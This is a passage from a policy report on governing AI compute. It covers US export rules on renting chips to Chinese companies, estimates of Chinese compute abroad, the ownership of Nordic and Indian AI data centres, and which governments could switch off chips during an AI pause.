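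BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule does not completely forbid rentals to Chinese companies. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work. An operator might try to stay below it by giving a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. The customer could run existing models on them but would struggle to train one large model across all ten. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also expects public comments to address how linked sites are added up. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

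The rule appears to leave out chips in the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and none of these takes place when Amazon buys chips for use in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap because its definition depends on where the user is, not on whether the chip has left the country. For now, American rules are stricter for a Chinese company renting from Nscale in Indonesia than for one renting from Amazon in Virginia.

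This may be less of a mistake than it looks, because the US government can already give Amazon orders that it cannot give Nscale. But the government needs to know who the customers are to use that authority.

### Closing the route or leaving it open

Supporters of the House bill first argued for consistency. Representative Huizenga said that if a Chinese company can't buy a chip, it shouldn't be able to rent it either. BIS gives more specific reasons for its rule, including the danger that Chinese developers will use rented computing to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

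According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of export controls make a further argument. They think AI may soon be able to build its own successors with little human help, and that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing. They also think the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On this view, closing the rental route would make an American slowdown easier to justify.

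Others, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. If Chinese developers stay dependent on American computing, Washington can still cut them off later. But those developers would keep the models they had already trained. Beijing is also pursuing self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, so American restraint would probably delay it only modestly.

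In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the ratio of American to Chinese compute doubles in 2027, from 6 to 12. Besides applying the rental rule, the government in that scenario stops smuggling and cancels the H200 licences, so the result doesn't show how much the rule would achieve alone.

For a pause, the location of the chips may matter more than who rents them. Indonesia could switch off the chips Tencent uses there without Beijing's consent, and the US government could do the same to chips that a Chinese customer rents from Oracle. Only the Chinese government can reliably switch off chips in China. The United States currently restricts rentals abroad while allowing licensed sales of the H200 to China. If Chinese companies respond by buying H200s for use at home, the policy will have moved computing into China from places where other governments could stop it.

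That risk depends on how much of the rented computing Chinese companies can replace. If they can't get enough H200s, Huawei chips or smuggled chips, closing the route will leave them with less computing. With the H200 licences still available, a good part of the rented computing looks replaceable.

Leaving rentals entirely unregulated would also prepare governments poorly for a pause, because they would not know which chips Chinese companies were using. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot understand China's use of computing without examining cloud providers' operations, and calls for a rule requiring them to know their customers.

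Rhodium Group's transactional scenario is a possible compromise. The US government would close the unregulated route but let Chinese companies rent from American hyperscalers, because it can give orders to their head offices. For a pause, this seems better than either a complete ban or the situation before November. Its main drawback is that Chinese developers would still get more computing than under strict enforcement, and would take the trained models back to China.

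### Beijing's authority over Chinese companies abroad

Chinese law gives the government several ways to influence what companies do outside the country. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Like the CLOUD Act, it mostly concerns information rather than shutting down machines, though it gets a lot of attention in Western debates about Chinese cloud companies.

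Rules on investment and data may be more useful for controlling compute. China's 2018 rules on outbound investment cover projects that a company carries out through a foreign subsidiary it controls. They let officials learn about large data centre projects abroad and refuse permission for some of them. Renting chips is a purchase of services, so these rules probably do not apply to Tencent's lease in Indonesia. But a company must pass a security assessment before sending important data out of China for training, and officials could refuse approval.

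The Chinese government may not need a statute that mentions foreign data centres. The senior managers of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance mostly work in China, and the companies need official licences for their main businesses. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, Chinese regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange within a year. A company that defied an order to stop training models in Indonesia could expect similar treatment.

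#### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government already intervenes in which AI chips Chinese companies buy. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance was spending a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips, partly to protect itself against geopolitical risks and partly because the Chinese government wanted it to.

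This pressure seems to have worked better in China than abroad. ByteDance bought more Chinese chips while arranging to use 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, leading Chinese developers increasingly accept that domestic chips are unlikely to catch up soon, and have looked for ways to rent Nvidia's next generation. Beijing may have made foreign rentals more attractive by discouraging purchases of American chips for use in China.

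Beijing may be able to control its companies' foreign computing even though it has not stopped the rentals. It has had no obvious reason to stop them, because they give Chinese developers better chips without making data centres in China depend on American supplies. In a pause it would have to issue explicit orders, which companies would take more seriously than encouragement to buy local products.

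#### What Beijing could promise in a pause

China could credibly promise to shut down the data centres that its companies own abroad, because it controls the parent companies and the host states could check that the sites had shut down. If Alibaba refused to shut down a data centre in Germany, for example, the German authorities could cut its power.

A promise that Chinese tenants would stop their work would be even easier to check. The home governments of Nscale and Oracle could ask the companies for their billing records without sending inspectors to China. To check on AI chips in China, other countries would need Beijing to admit inspectors or monitoring equipment.

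However, Nscale could then rent Tencent's chips to another customer, unless Britain or Indonesia ordered it not to. A Chinese promise about tenants would therefore be useful mainly as an addition to the host states' orders. It would stop Chinese developers from moving their work to countries that had not joined the pause, which host states could not do alone.

Beijing also could not answer for companies whose Chinese ownership it did not know about. A business like Megaspeed, whose owners may have ties to China, could deny that Chinese orders applied to it. Chinese companies that rent chips through foreign intermediaries to get around US rules may also hide the arrangement from their own government, particularly if they have sent data abroad without permission. The American requirement to investigate customers' ownership would help, because the United States could then give Beijing a list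 of tenants to contact.

### How much compute Chinese companies use abroad

Nobody has published a reliable total. The known cases, including those in Malaysia, give a rough minimum:

| Supplier | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aolani Cloud | 85,000 | 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia |
| Nscale | About 100,000 | $3 billion of leases at $30,000 per H100-equivalent |
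| Megaspeed | About 190,000 | 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at its sites |
| Total | About 375,000 | |

Each row could be wrong by a wide margin. The Nscale figure is based on the assumption that its leases bring in about as much as the chips cost. If customers signed for only a year or two, the same 3 billion dollars would rent more chips, and if the price included a large profit, it would rent fewer. The Megaspeed figure is based on Epoch AI's conversion for the chips that the company imported but Nvidia did not find. It is also based on the assumption that all of Megaspeed's customers are Chinese, which may not be true. Some of the chips in the table may not be running yet.

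A total of 375,000 would be just under 1 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That total leaves out Chinese customers of Oracle and other American providers, and any leases that journalists haven't discovered.

The amount of computing available to rent suggests an upper limit on how much Chinese companies could be renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers sold from 2022 to 2025. About 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, and about 9 million after also subtracting computing reserved for the leading American AI developers. If Chinese companies rented 5 to 10 percent of that, they would have 450,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. These percentages are guesses, but a much higher share would be hard to reconcile with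 the few large leases that reporters have found.

Another method is to estimate how much computing Chinese companies need and subtract what they have in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates demand at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025 leaves about 800,000. But ChinaTalk's own estimate of supply is almost the same as its estimate of demand, so subtracting that instead would leave close to nothing. The estimates may also refer to different months, and computing capacity is growing so fast that a few months could account for much of the difference. The method is too imprecise to improve on the count of known leases.

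A reasonable range is therefore 400,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 to 2 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That would be between a fifth and a little under half of the AI compute located in China at the end of 2025.

#### Why so little of it appears in Richardson and colleagues' data

In the sample of data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues collected, Chinese companies operated 6 percent of the AI projects, but these projects accounted for 0 percent of the AI investment after rounding. Chinese companies could still be using several hundred thousand H100-equivalents abroad, because the sample assigns each project to its operator. Tencent's chips in Indonesia would count as British, and ByteDance's chips at Oracle would count as American if they were in Japan. The study did not cover chips in the United States.

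The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before ByteDance began renting from Aolani and well before Nscale's leases became public. Even an up-to-date version might find few large AI projects under Chinese operators, because US rules make it difficult for Chinese companies to buy the chips themselves. Until November 2026, the rules let them rent chips instead, which encouraged an arrangement that a count of operators misses.

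Projects also had to mention AI to count as AI projects, so the count might miss any unadvertised AI chips in a Huawei cloud in Zambia or Senegal. Such chips probably explain less of the gap than the leases do, because Huawei has few to spare.

The count by operator is the right one for estimating which governments could enforce a pause. The totals for Indonesia, Malaysia, the United States and other host states already include the rented chips, so adding them to China's 10 percent would count them twice. If those host states joined a pause but China refused, Chinese companies would lose their rented computing along with everyone else.

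## Foreign-owned AI data centres in the Nordic countries

Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Iceland are NATO allies of the United States. A US disagreement with them over AI chips in the region would therefore be more like the 1982 pipeline dispute than like a disagreement with Malaysia or the Gulf states. American companies own or rent much of the region's AI computing, but British, Dutch and French companies are also building there.

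### Why AI companies build in the region

Fafo's *Datasenternæringen i Norge* (2026), a fact sheet from a Norwegian research foundation, attributes Norway's appeal as a data centre location to its political stability, hydropower, fibre connections, open land and cold climate, which reduces the need for cooling. Cheap electricity matters most. Sweden also has a lot of hydropower, Iceland has both hydropower and geothermal energy, and Denmark has wind power. In Finland, the energy company Fortum offers hyperscalers sites where it can recover their waste heat for district heating, according to Datacenter Forum (2026). Developers can train AI models far from their customers because a few extra milliseconds of delay do not affect a training run.

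Grid connections are now harder to get than land. In June 2026 Norway's larger data centres had just under 800 megawatts of connected capacity. Developers had reserved another 3,796 megawatts and were queuing for 8,047 more, but people in the industry told Fafo that only about a third of the requested capacity was likely to be built. On 9 November the state grid operator, Statnett, temporarily stopped reserving capacity for data centres, according to Baxtel's *Norway Data Center Market*.

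### How much AI compute the Nordic countries have

Company announcements give figures for some sites:

| Country | Site or project | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips planned for Narvik in 2027 | About 270,000 |
| Finland | Up to 60,000 chips at Nebius's Mäntsälä site when full | At least 60,000 |
| Sweden | 20,000 chips that Microsoft announced for three sites in 2024 | At least 20,000 |
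| Iceland | 4,600 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips that Nscale planned for 2026 | About 11,500 |
| Denmark | 1,528 H100s in the Gefion supercomputer | About 1,500 |

The conversion for Narvik assumes that a Rubin chip is about nine times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit calculations. The figures for Finland and Sweden assume that each chip is at least as fast as an H100. The five entries add up to about 360,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Three quarters of the five-entry total is in buildings still under construction. The table leaves out sites with no published chip counts, including those of Google and Meta.

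Norway's electricity figures allow an upper estimate of how many AI chips it has. Cryptocurrency miners use roughly 200 of the 800 connected megawatts. If AI chips filled the rest as densely as at the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, at about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Norway would have about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 percent of the world total. The real figure must be much lower. For example, TikTok uses a 110-megawatt site near Hamar to store data, according to Norway's energy regulator, NVE (2026).

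### Narvik

The largest AI project in Norway is at Kvandal, near the Arctic port of Narvik. Its owners and tenants have changed several times since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced it in July 2025. Under the original plan, the site would belong to a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI would be the first customer, and the site would have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

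OpenAI never signed a final contract. In early 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the joint venture for more shares in Nscale, and Microsoft took the computing capacity that OpenAI had been expected to rent, according to Aker (2026). Nscale (2026) says it alone manages the 230-megawatt campus. Microsoft's 30,000 Rubin chips are in addition to an earlier commitment to spend $6.2 billion at the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

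OpenAI may still use the chips. It told ITPro that it would work with Microsoft to get computing capacity in Norway (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, 2026). *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer in September, which shows how hard it is to track a site's tenants from press reports.

By the middle of 2026, the campus had 230 megawatts reserved but only 5 connected. Builders expect to finish three buildings with 100 megawatts in 2027.

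A separate company, Nordscale Operations, looks after the buildings. Nscale set it up with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, and owns 51 percent, while Nordkraft owns 49 percent (Nscale, 2026). Nordkraft belongs to local municipalities and a Swedish energy company, and it also owns the regional power grid. If Norway ordered a shutdown, the staff who switched off the site would work for a company that Norwegian municipalities partly own through Nordkraft.

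#### Is Nscale British?

Nscale has its headquarters in London. Its largest shareholder is Norwegian. FGS Global (2026), which lobbies for Nscale in Washington, reported that an Aker company owned 22.68 percent. *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026), citing Nscale's application to list its shares in New York, reports that Nvidia holds more than 5 percent, without voting rights. A New York listing would bring Nscale under American securities law but would not move its headquarters, so Britain would remain its home state.

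In February 2026, Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan backed by chips in Norway, Iceland, Portugal and the United Kingdom, with funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx as the main lenders (Nscale, 2026). If a long pause stopped Nscale's income and it defaulted, the lenders could take the chips and try to sell them to a buyer in a country that had not joined the pause agreement. The agreement would have to prevent such sales. The Norwegian state also has money at risk, because its export credit agency is one of the lenders to the Narvik site (Nscale, 2026).

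#### Who could stop the Narvik chips

Norway could disconnect the site. Britain could order Nscale to switch off the chips, and the company's Norwegian subsidiaries would probably obey unless Norway objected.

The US government could order Microsoft to stop using these chips. Microsoft has a multi-year contract to rent them, so it could keep paying and leave them idle. That would cost about $1.2 billion a year if the $6.2 billion contract runs for five years, as the companies announced in 2025. Unless the contract lets Nscale take back unused capacity, Nscale could not rent the chips to anyone else without breaking the contract.

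### Google in Skien and Nebius in Mäntsälä

Google's campus at Gromstul, near the Norwegian town of Skien, has a much simpler structure. Google owns and runs it through a Norwegian subsidiary, WS Computing. The main site had 120 megawatts connected in June 2026, 24 times as much as Narvik, and another 120 reserved. Google does not publish the number of AI chips there.

The US government could order Google to shut down the site from California, and Norway could shut it down by cutting the power. If Norway wanted to keep the site running despite an American order, it could take over WS Computing, but the machines would still depend on Google's software. Many of them may be Google's TPUs, so a Norwegian administrator would struggle to find engineers outside Google who knew how to run them.

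Nebius runs its own data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland. The company began as the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest search company. It sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept the Finnish site. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the data centre lost its electricity supply and ran on diesel generators, according to press reports from 2022. A host state that wanted to stop a site quickly would therefore have to cut off its grid power and also either block fuel deliveries or send officials inside.

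| Role | Narvik | Skien | Mäntsälä |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings' owner | Nscale (UK) | Google (US) | Nebius (Netherlands) |
| Chips' owner | Nscale (UK) | Google (US) | Nebius (Netherlands) |
| Site operator | Nordscale (Norway, under British control) | WS Computing (Norway, under American control) | Nebius (Netherlands) |
| Tenant | Microsoft (US) | Google and its cloud customers | Nebius's cloud customers |
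| Host state | Norway | Norway | Finland |

Other European companies are following. The French AI developer Mistral said in February 2026 that it would invest 1.2 billion euros in computing at a site the Swedish company EcoDataCenter is building in Borlänge, Sweden. Nscale is working with Fortum on a data centre in Harjavalta, Finland, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News*.

Chinese companies are tenants here too. Nscale is developing a site for ByteDance at Glomfjord, south of Narvik, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). The site was six months behind schedule in October. A filing to Konkurransetilsynet (2025), Norway's competition authority, describes it as a data centre developed only to rent out AI chips. The site's chips will probably need an American licence under the November rule on Chinese customers.

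### Norway's register of data centres

Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority, Nkom, since 2025. Existing operators had until 1 July of that year, and Norway says its national register was the first in Europe, according to DCD (2025). By August 2026 the register listed 115 data centres and 61 commercial operators.

The duty to register applies to every company that sells data centre services and to companies that run data centres of more than 0.5 megawatts for their own use. According to Datacenter Forum, it does not apply to internal data centres of the armed forces, the police or the security service. Military AI chips could therefore be missing from the register.

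Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), the ministry's regulation, requires operators to report:

- their name, registration number, website, and address in Norway or at their main office in the European Economic Area;
- a representative who can meet officials in person and has the authority to answer them;
- where their data centres are, what services they offer and when they expect to start;
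- how much electrical power they have contracted for, and what share they will use to mine cryptocurrency;
- which Norwegian public bodies are their customers.

Operators must report changes within two weeks. The named representative would be useful in a pause because Nkom would know whom to call at each site. But the form covers cryptocurrency and not AI, and operators must list a main office only if it is in Europe. Google's entry can therefore give only the name and details of WS Computing and omit Google's main office in California.

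The law also covers only those who run the physical site. Microsoft does not have to register for using Nscale's chips at Narvik.

#### What Nkom can order

In a crisis, Nkom can order operators to run their services with staff and technical systems in Norway. It can also tell them which important customers to reconnect first after an interruption, and fine companies up to 5 percent of their annual sales. These powers are meant to keep data centres running, so Norway could more easily use them against an American shutdown order than to carry out a pause. It would need a different legal basis for a pause.

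A fine would not by itself restart Google's machines. But an order from Nkom would give Google the excuse that Dresser used in 1982.

The Norwegian government may extend its powers. *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, a chapter of its data centre strategy, says operators should keep up-to-date names and contact details for their customers and share these details with the authorities under certain conditions. This is meant to fight crime, as foreign states have posed as ordinary businesses to rent Norwegian servers for cyberattacks. The same records would help officials identify who rents AI chips. The strategy also proposes studying whether Norway needs more data centres with Norwegian majority owners.

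### EU reporting

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year, unless they are used only for defence and civil protection. A 2024 regulation specifies what operators report, including the owner's and operator's names, floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, reused heat, and server and storage capacity. The first reports were due in September 2024. The public sees only combined figures, because the EU treats data on individual sites as confidential.

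The directive applies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. It does not bind Norway or Iceland unless they agree to adopt it, and adoption is politically difficult in Norway. In January 2025 the Centre Party left Norway's government because the Labour Party wanted to adopt three older EU energy laws. One of them was the 2018 version of the directive, which did not require data centres to report.

| Fact a pause would need | Norwegian register | EU reports |
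|---|---|---|
| Location of the site | Yes | Yes |
| Site's operator | Yes | Yes |
| Site's owner | No | Yes, by name |
| Ultimate parent company | No | No |
| Electrical capacity | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of AI chips | No | No |
| Owner of the chips | No | No |
| Tenants | Only Norwegian public bodies | No |

Officials could only roughly estimate the number of chips from electrical capacity. To find a parent company, they could look up an operator's registration number in company records. Norway also has a register of the people who ultimately own or control companies, but it covers only holdings above 25 percent, and Aker's stake in Nscale is just below that.

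Electricity data would help check compliance. NVE already combines Nkom's register with information from Statnett and from Elhub, the national database of meter readings. If power use at Narvik fell from 230 megawatts to 10, the government would know within a day that most of the chips were off. A smaller fall would be harder to interpret at a site like Skien, which has many kinds of machines.

The easiest improvement would be to add four questions to the registration form: how many AI chips are on the site, what type they are, who owns them, and who rents them. The regulation already lets Nkom design the form, though the ministry might have to amend the list of required information first.

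### National and EU powers

The EU cannot shut down a data centre, because it has no police and its treaties leave national security to each member state. Finland can therefore order Nebius to stop operating its data centre there, and it controls the officials who would enforce the order. Member states also make the final decision on blocking foreign takeovers, although the European Commission can give its opinion.

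The EU is responsible for trade policy and most single-market rules. Under its AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. That would stop sales of the model in Europe, but it would not stop the chips from running.

The quickest route to an EU-wide pause might be Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets national ministers adopt emergency economic measures by a qualified majority. In October 2022, after Russia had cut its gas supplies, they used it to require every member state to reduce peak-hour electricity use by 5 percent. An order to switch off AI chips would go much further, and a company might challenge it in court. National governments would still have to carry it out.

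Such a law would not apply in Norway or Iceland. Both are in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), but they are not EU members and run their own trade and foreign policies. EU market laws take effect there only after a joint committee adds them to the EEA agreement. The committee added the EU's data protection regulation in July 2018, less than two months after it took effect in the EU, but other laws have taken years. It would be safer to have Norway and Iceland sign a pause agreement themselves. Norway is especially important because it may soon have more AI compute than the other four countries, if the Narvik project stays on schedule.

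### The International Criminal Court's email

Europeans have become more worried about American cloud companies since 2025. In that year, Synergy Research Group estimated that European providers had about 15 percent of the European cloud market.

The case politicians mention most often is that of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider.

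Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, Khan. These statements are compatible, since one person can be disconnected without services to the court being suspended. They do not establish whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected Khan, or whether the court had a real choice. Later in 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative.

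The dispute is good evidence that American sanctions can cut off a customer in a friendly country without that country's consent. It is less informative about AI data centres, because closing one account costs a company almost nothing and leaves its machines running. Denmark had a more direct reason to worry in January 2026, when Trump tried to gain control of Greenland by threatening tariffs on Denmark and other European countries, including Norway, Sweden and Finland.

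In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. He said Microsoft would write this promise into its contracts with European governments, keep copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to continue the service if it had to stop. These measures are meant to protect hospitals and ministries, but they would also make it easier to restart AI chips that Washington had ordered Microsoft to switch off as part of an AI pause. Microsoft could exclude AI training from the promise without weakening it much for most customers.

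### Ownership tests for cloud companies

France has one of the strictest European tests for whether a cloud company is safe from foreign orders. To get its SecNumCloud security label, a company must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may not hold more than 24 percent each or 39 percent together. An early draft of an EU-wide cloud certificate also required companies seeking its highest level to have an EU headquarters and be free from foreign control. Several governments, including those of Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, objected that this would shut out good American services, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

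The argument returned in 2026 with the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU law meant to expand data centre capacity and set common rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. European cloud companies want the rules to consider who owns and controls a provider, while American companies would prefer rules based on where the data are and how well the provider protects them. In January 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it restrict suppliers established in, or controlled from, countries it considers a cybersecurity risk. The control test is aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

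The three Nordic sites would do very differently under these tests:

| Test | Google in Skien | Nscale in Narvik | Nebius in Mäntsälä |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site in the EU | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Site in the EEA | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Headquarters in the EU | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| French limits on foreign shareholders | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |

Nebius probably fails the last test because its shares trade in New York and many of its investors are American. A Norwegian company would fail the French test too, even though Norway is in the single market. The Norwegian government therefore has an interest in getting the EU to write "EEA" instead of "EU".

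These tests affect which companies European governments buy from, and so which companies grow, but none of them determines who may order a shutdown. If the tests move a large amount of AI work from Google and Microsoft to Nebius and Mistral, fewer of Europe's chips will be under US jurisdiction, and a pause will depend more on the Netherlands, France and the host states.

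## AI data centres in India built by US and Indian companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani have each promised to invest $15 billion or more in India, but few of the AI chips this money could buy are in the country yet. The largest group of chips with a published count belongs to private companies in a government scheme, the IndiaAI Mission, and amounts to about 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute.

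### Promised investment and installed chips

| Company or scheme | Announced | AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion by 2030, for 1 gigawatt | None, as the site is under construction |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion from 2026 to 2029 | Some, number unpublished |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, in all its businesses | Some, number unpublished |
| Reliance | About $110 billion over seven years | Some, number unpublished |
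| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Mainly provides buildings for other companies' chips |
| Yotta | $7.5 billion, for 95,000 Nvidia chips near Delhi | Part of the IndiaAI total |
| IndiaAI Mission | 200,000 chips | At least 38,000 under contract, fewer in use |

The Microsoft, Amazon and Reliance figures come from the companies' announcements between December 2025 and February 2026. Adani's pledge appears in Adani Enterprises' *Adani Commits USD 100 Bn to Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), and Yotta's plan in Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. Adding up the column would give a misleading total because Amazon's figure includes its online shop, and some of Adani's money may pay for the buildings that will hold Google's chips.

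Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing power. Adani's finance chief put construction costs at 700 to 750 million rupees per megawatt, or about $8 million, according to Outlook Business' *30,000 crore for 400 MW*. That figure excludes the chips, which the customer supplies. At that price, $100 billion would pay for about 12 gigawatts of data centres without chips. The same sum would pay for less than 3 gigawatts at the $37.9 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE.

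By the same comparison, Google's $15 billion is less than half the cost of a full gigawatt. Google's own TPUs probably cost it less than Nvidia's chips would, but it may still have to spend more than it has announced to fill the site with chips.

Nobody has published a count of all the AI chips in India. Property consultancies put the country's total data centre capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, most of it for ordinary servers. If we guess that a tenth of that capacity holds AI chips, as densely as the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia does, India would have about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4 percent of the world total in mid-2026.

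### Google's site in Visakhapatnam

Google plans three campuses in Visakhapatnam, a port in the state of Andhra Pradesh, and began construction on 28 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Google Breaks Ground on India AI Hub, Launching a National Industrial Ecosystem* (2026). In October, excavators were still clearing forest and farmland. Activists want the state to stop approving new data centres until it publishes independent environmental studies, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026).

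*Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (Aruna, 2026) reports that the state's chief minister expects to open the site on that date, India's Independence Day. Adani's slower timetable allows two and a half years for the first 400 megawatts, so that phase would finish in late 2028 or early 2029, depending on the starting date. The whole project would take 40 to 48 months. The builder, AdaniConneX, had about 55 megawatts operating across India, according to Adani Enterprises' *Business Segment Performance Review*, so the first phase is about seven times that capacity.

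| Part of the project | Who owns or provides it | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Adani project companies, which bought or leased it from the state | Firm |
| Buildings | AdaniConneX for the first 400 megawatts, then also Airtel's Nxtra | Fairly firm |
| Power lines | Google pays for them | Their eventual owner is unclear |
| Undersea cables | Google, probably with partners | Inferred |
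| Cable landing station | Airtel, an Indian telecoms company | Fairly firm |
| AI chips | Google | Fairly firm |

Google works through an Indian subsidiary, Raiden Infotech, which asked Andhra Pradesh to let its partners claim the data centre project's incentives, according to Business Today's *Andhra Pradesh approves transfer of 480 acres of land* (2025). The incentives are worth up to 220 billion rupees, or about $2.5 billion, and include a 25 percent discount on land (The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025)).

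AdaniConneX is only half Indian-owned. According to Adani Enterprises' *Adani and Google partner to build India's largest data centre campus*, the other half belongs to EdgeConneX, an American data centre company that the Swedish investment firm EQT bought in 2020. The US government would gain little from pressuring EdgeConneX, because it can directly order Google to switch off the chips.

A long pause would also affect the project's lenders. Adani wants to borrow 70 to 80 percent of the construction cost and repay the loans from service contracts lasting about ten years. The lenders would lose nothing if Google kept paying while its chips were off, but if it stopped, AdaniConneX could default on more than $2 billion, and Indian banks and ministers would have a strong reason to want the site running again. A pause agreement could avoid this by requiring tenants to keep paying rent.

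Google will also assemble complete racks of AI chips in Visakhapatnam, according to *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Inspectors would therefore have to check the factory and its warehouse as well as the three campuses. Local workers would learn to assemble the hardware, but running TPUs also requires Google's software.

Microsoft and Amazon run their own cloud regions in India, but neither company publishes how much of its Indian spending is for AI chips.

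### Indian-owned projects

Reliance is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar, due in 2027. Indian ownership of a site does not guarantee Indian control of its chips. In August 2025 Google agreed to set up a cloud region in Jamnagar for Reliance, which would supply the power. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' new data centre business, starting with 100 megawatts.

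Richardson and colleagues listed India among the countries with more than $10 billion of data centre projects that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Some of these projects had no identifiable operator at all, so the figure is weak evidence of Indian control.

#### The IndiaAI Mission

Private companies buy most of the IndiaAI chips and rent them out at low prices, and the Indian government pays part of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers. The companies include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The chips are in six cities, including Mumbai, Hyderabad and Jamnagar (Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*).

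In February 2026 the government's press office, PIB, said the scheme had "onboarded" more than 38,000 chips. A later report, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, raised the total to 62,000 and gave the target of 200,000. "Onboarded" means a company has agreed to supply the chips, which may not be running yet. By June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved in the first two rounds, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

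Even fewer are in use. A letter to the companies, which the Economic Times obtained and veda.ng summarises, gave these numbers:

| Stage | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used | 7,418 | 22% |

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That equals about ten days' use of 38,000 chips. One developer, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, so the figure apparently leaves out the largest users.

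The government is responding to weak demand in two ways. In the next round, which covers 10,000 chips, it will buy five years of computing in advance and pass it on to users. It would then be both the customer and the host state, and could leave those chips idle without breaking anyone's contract. Officials also told Business Standard that they would encourage the companies to sell spare computing to customers worldwide.

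India is both the host and the home state for most of these chips, and the US government could influence their owners mainly by threatening to withhold future supplies. One exception is the bidder Netmagic, which belongs to Japan's NTT. Another is the scheme's Amazon-designed chips, which are probably in data centres that Amazon runs, since Amazon normally rents its chips out instead of selling them.

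### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

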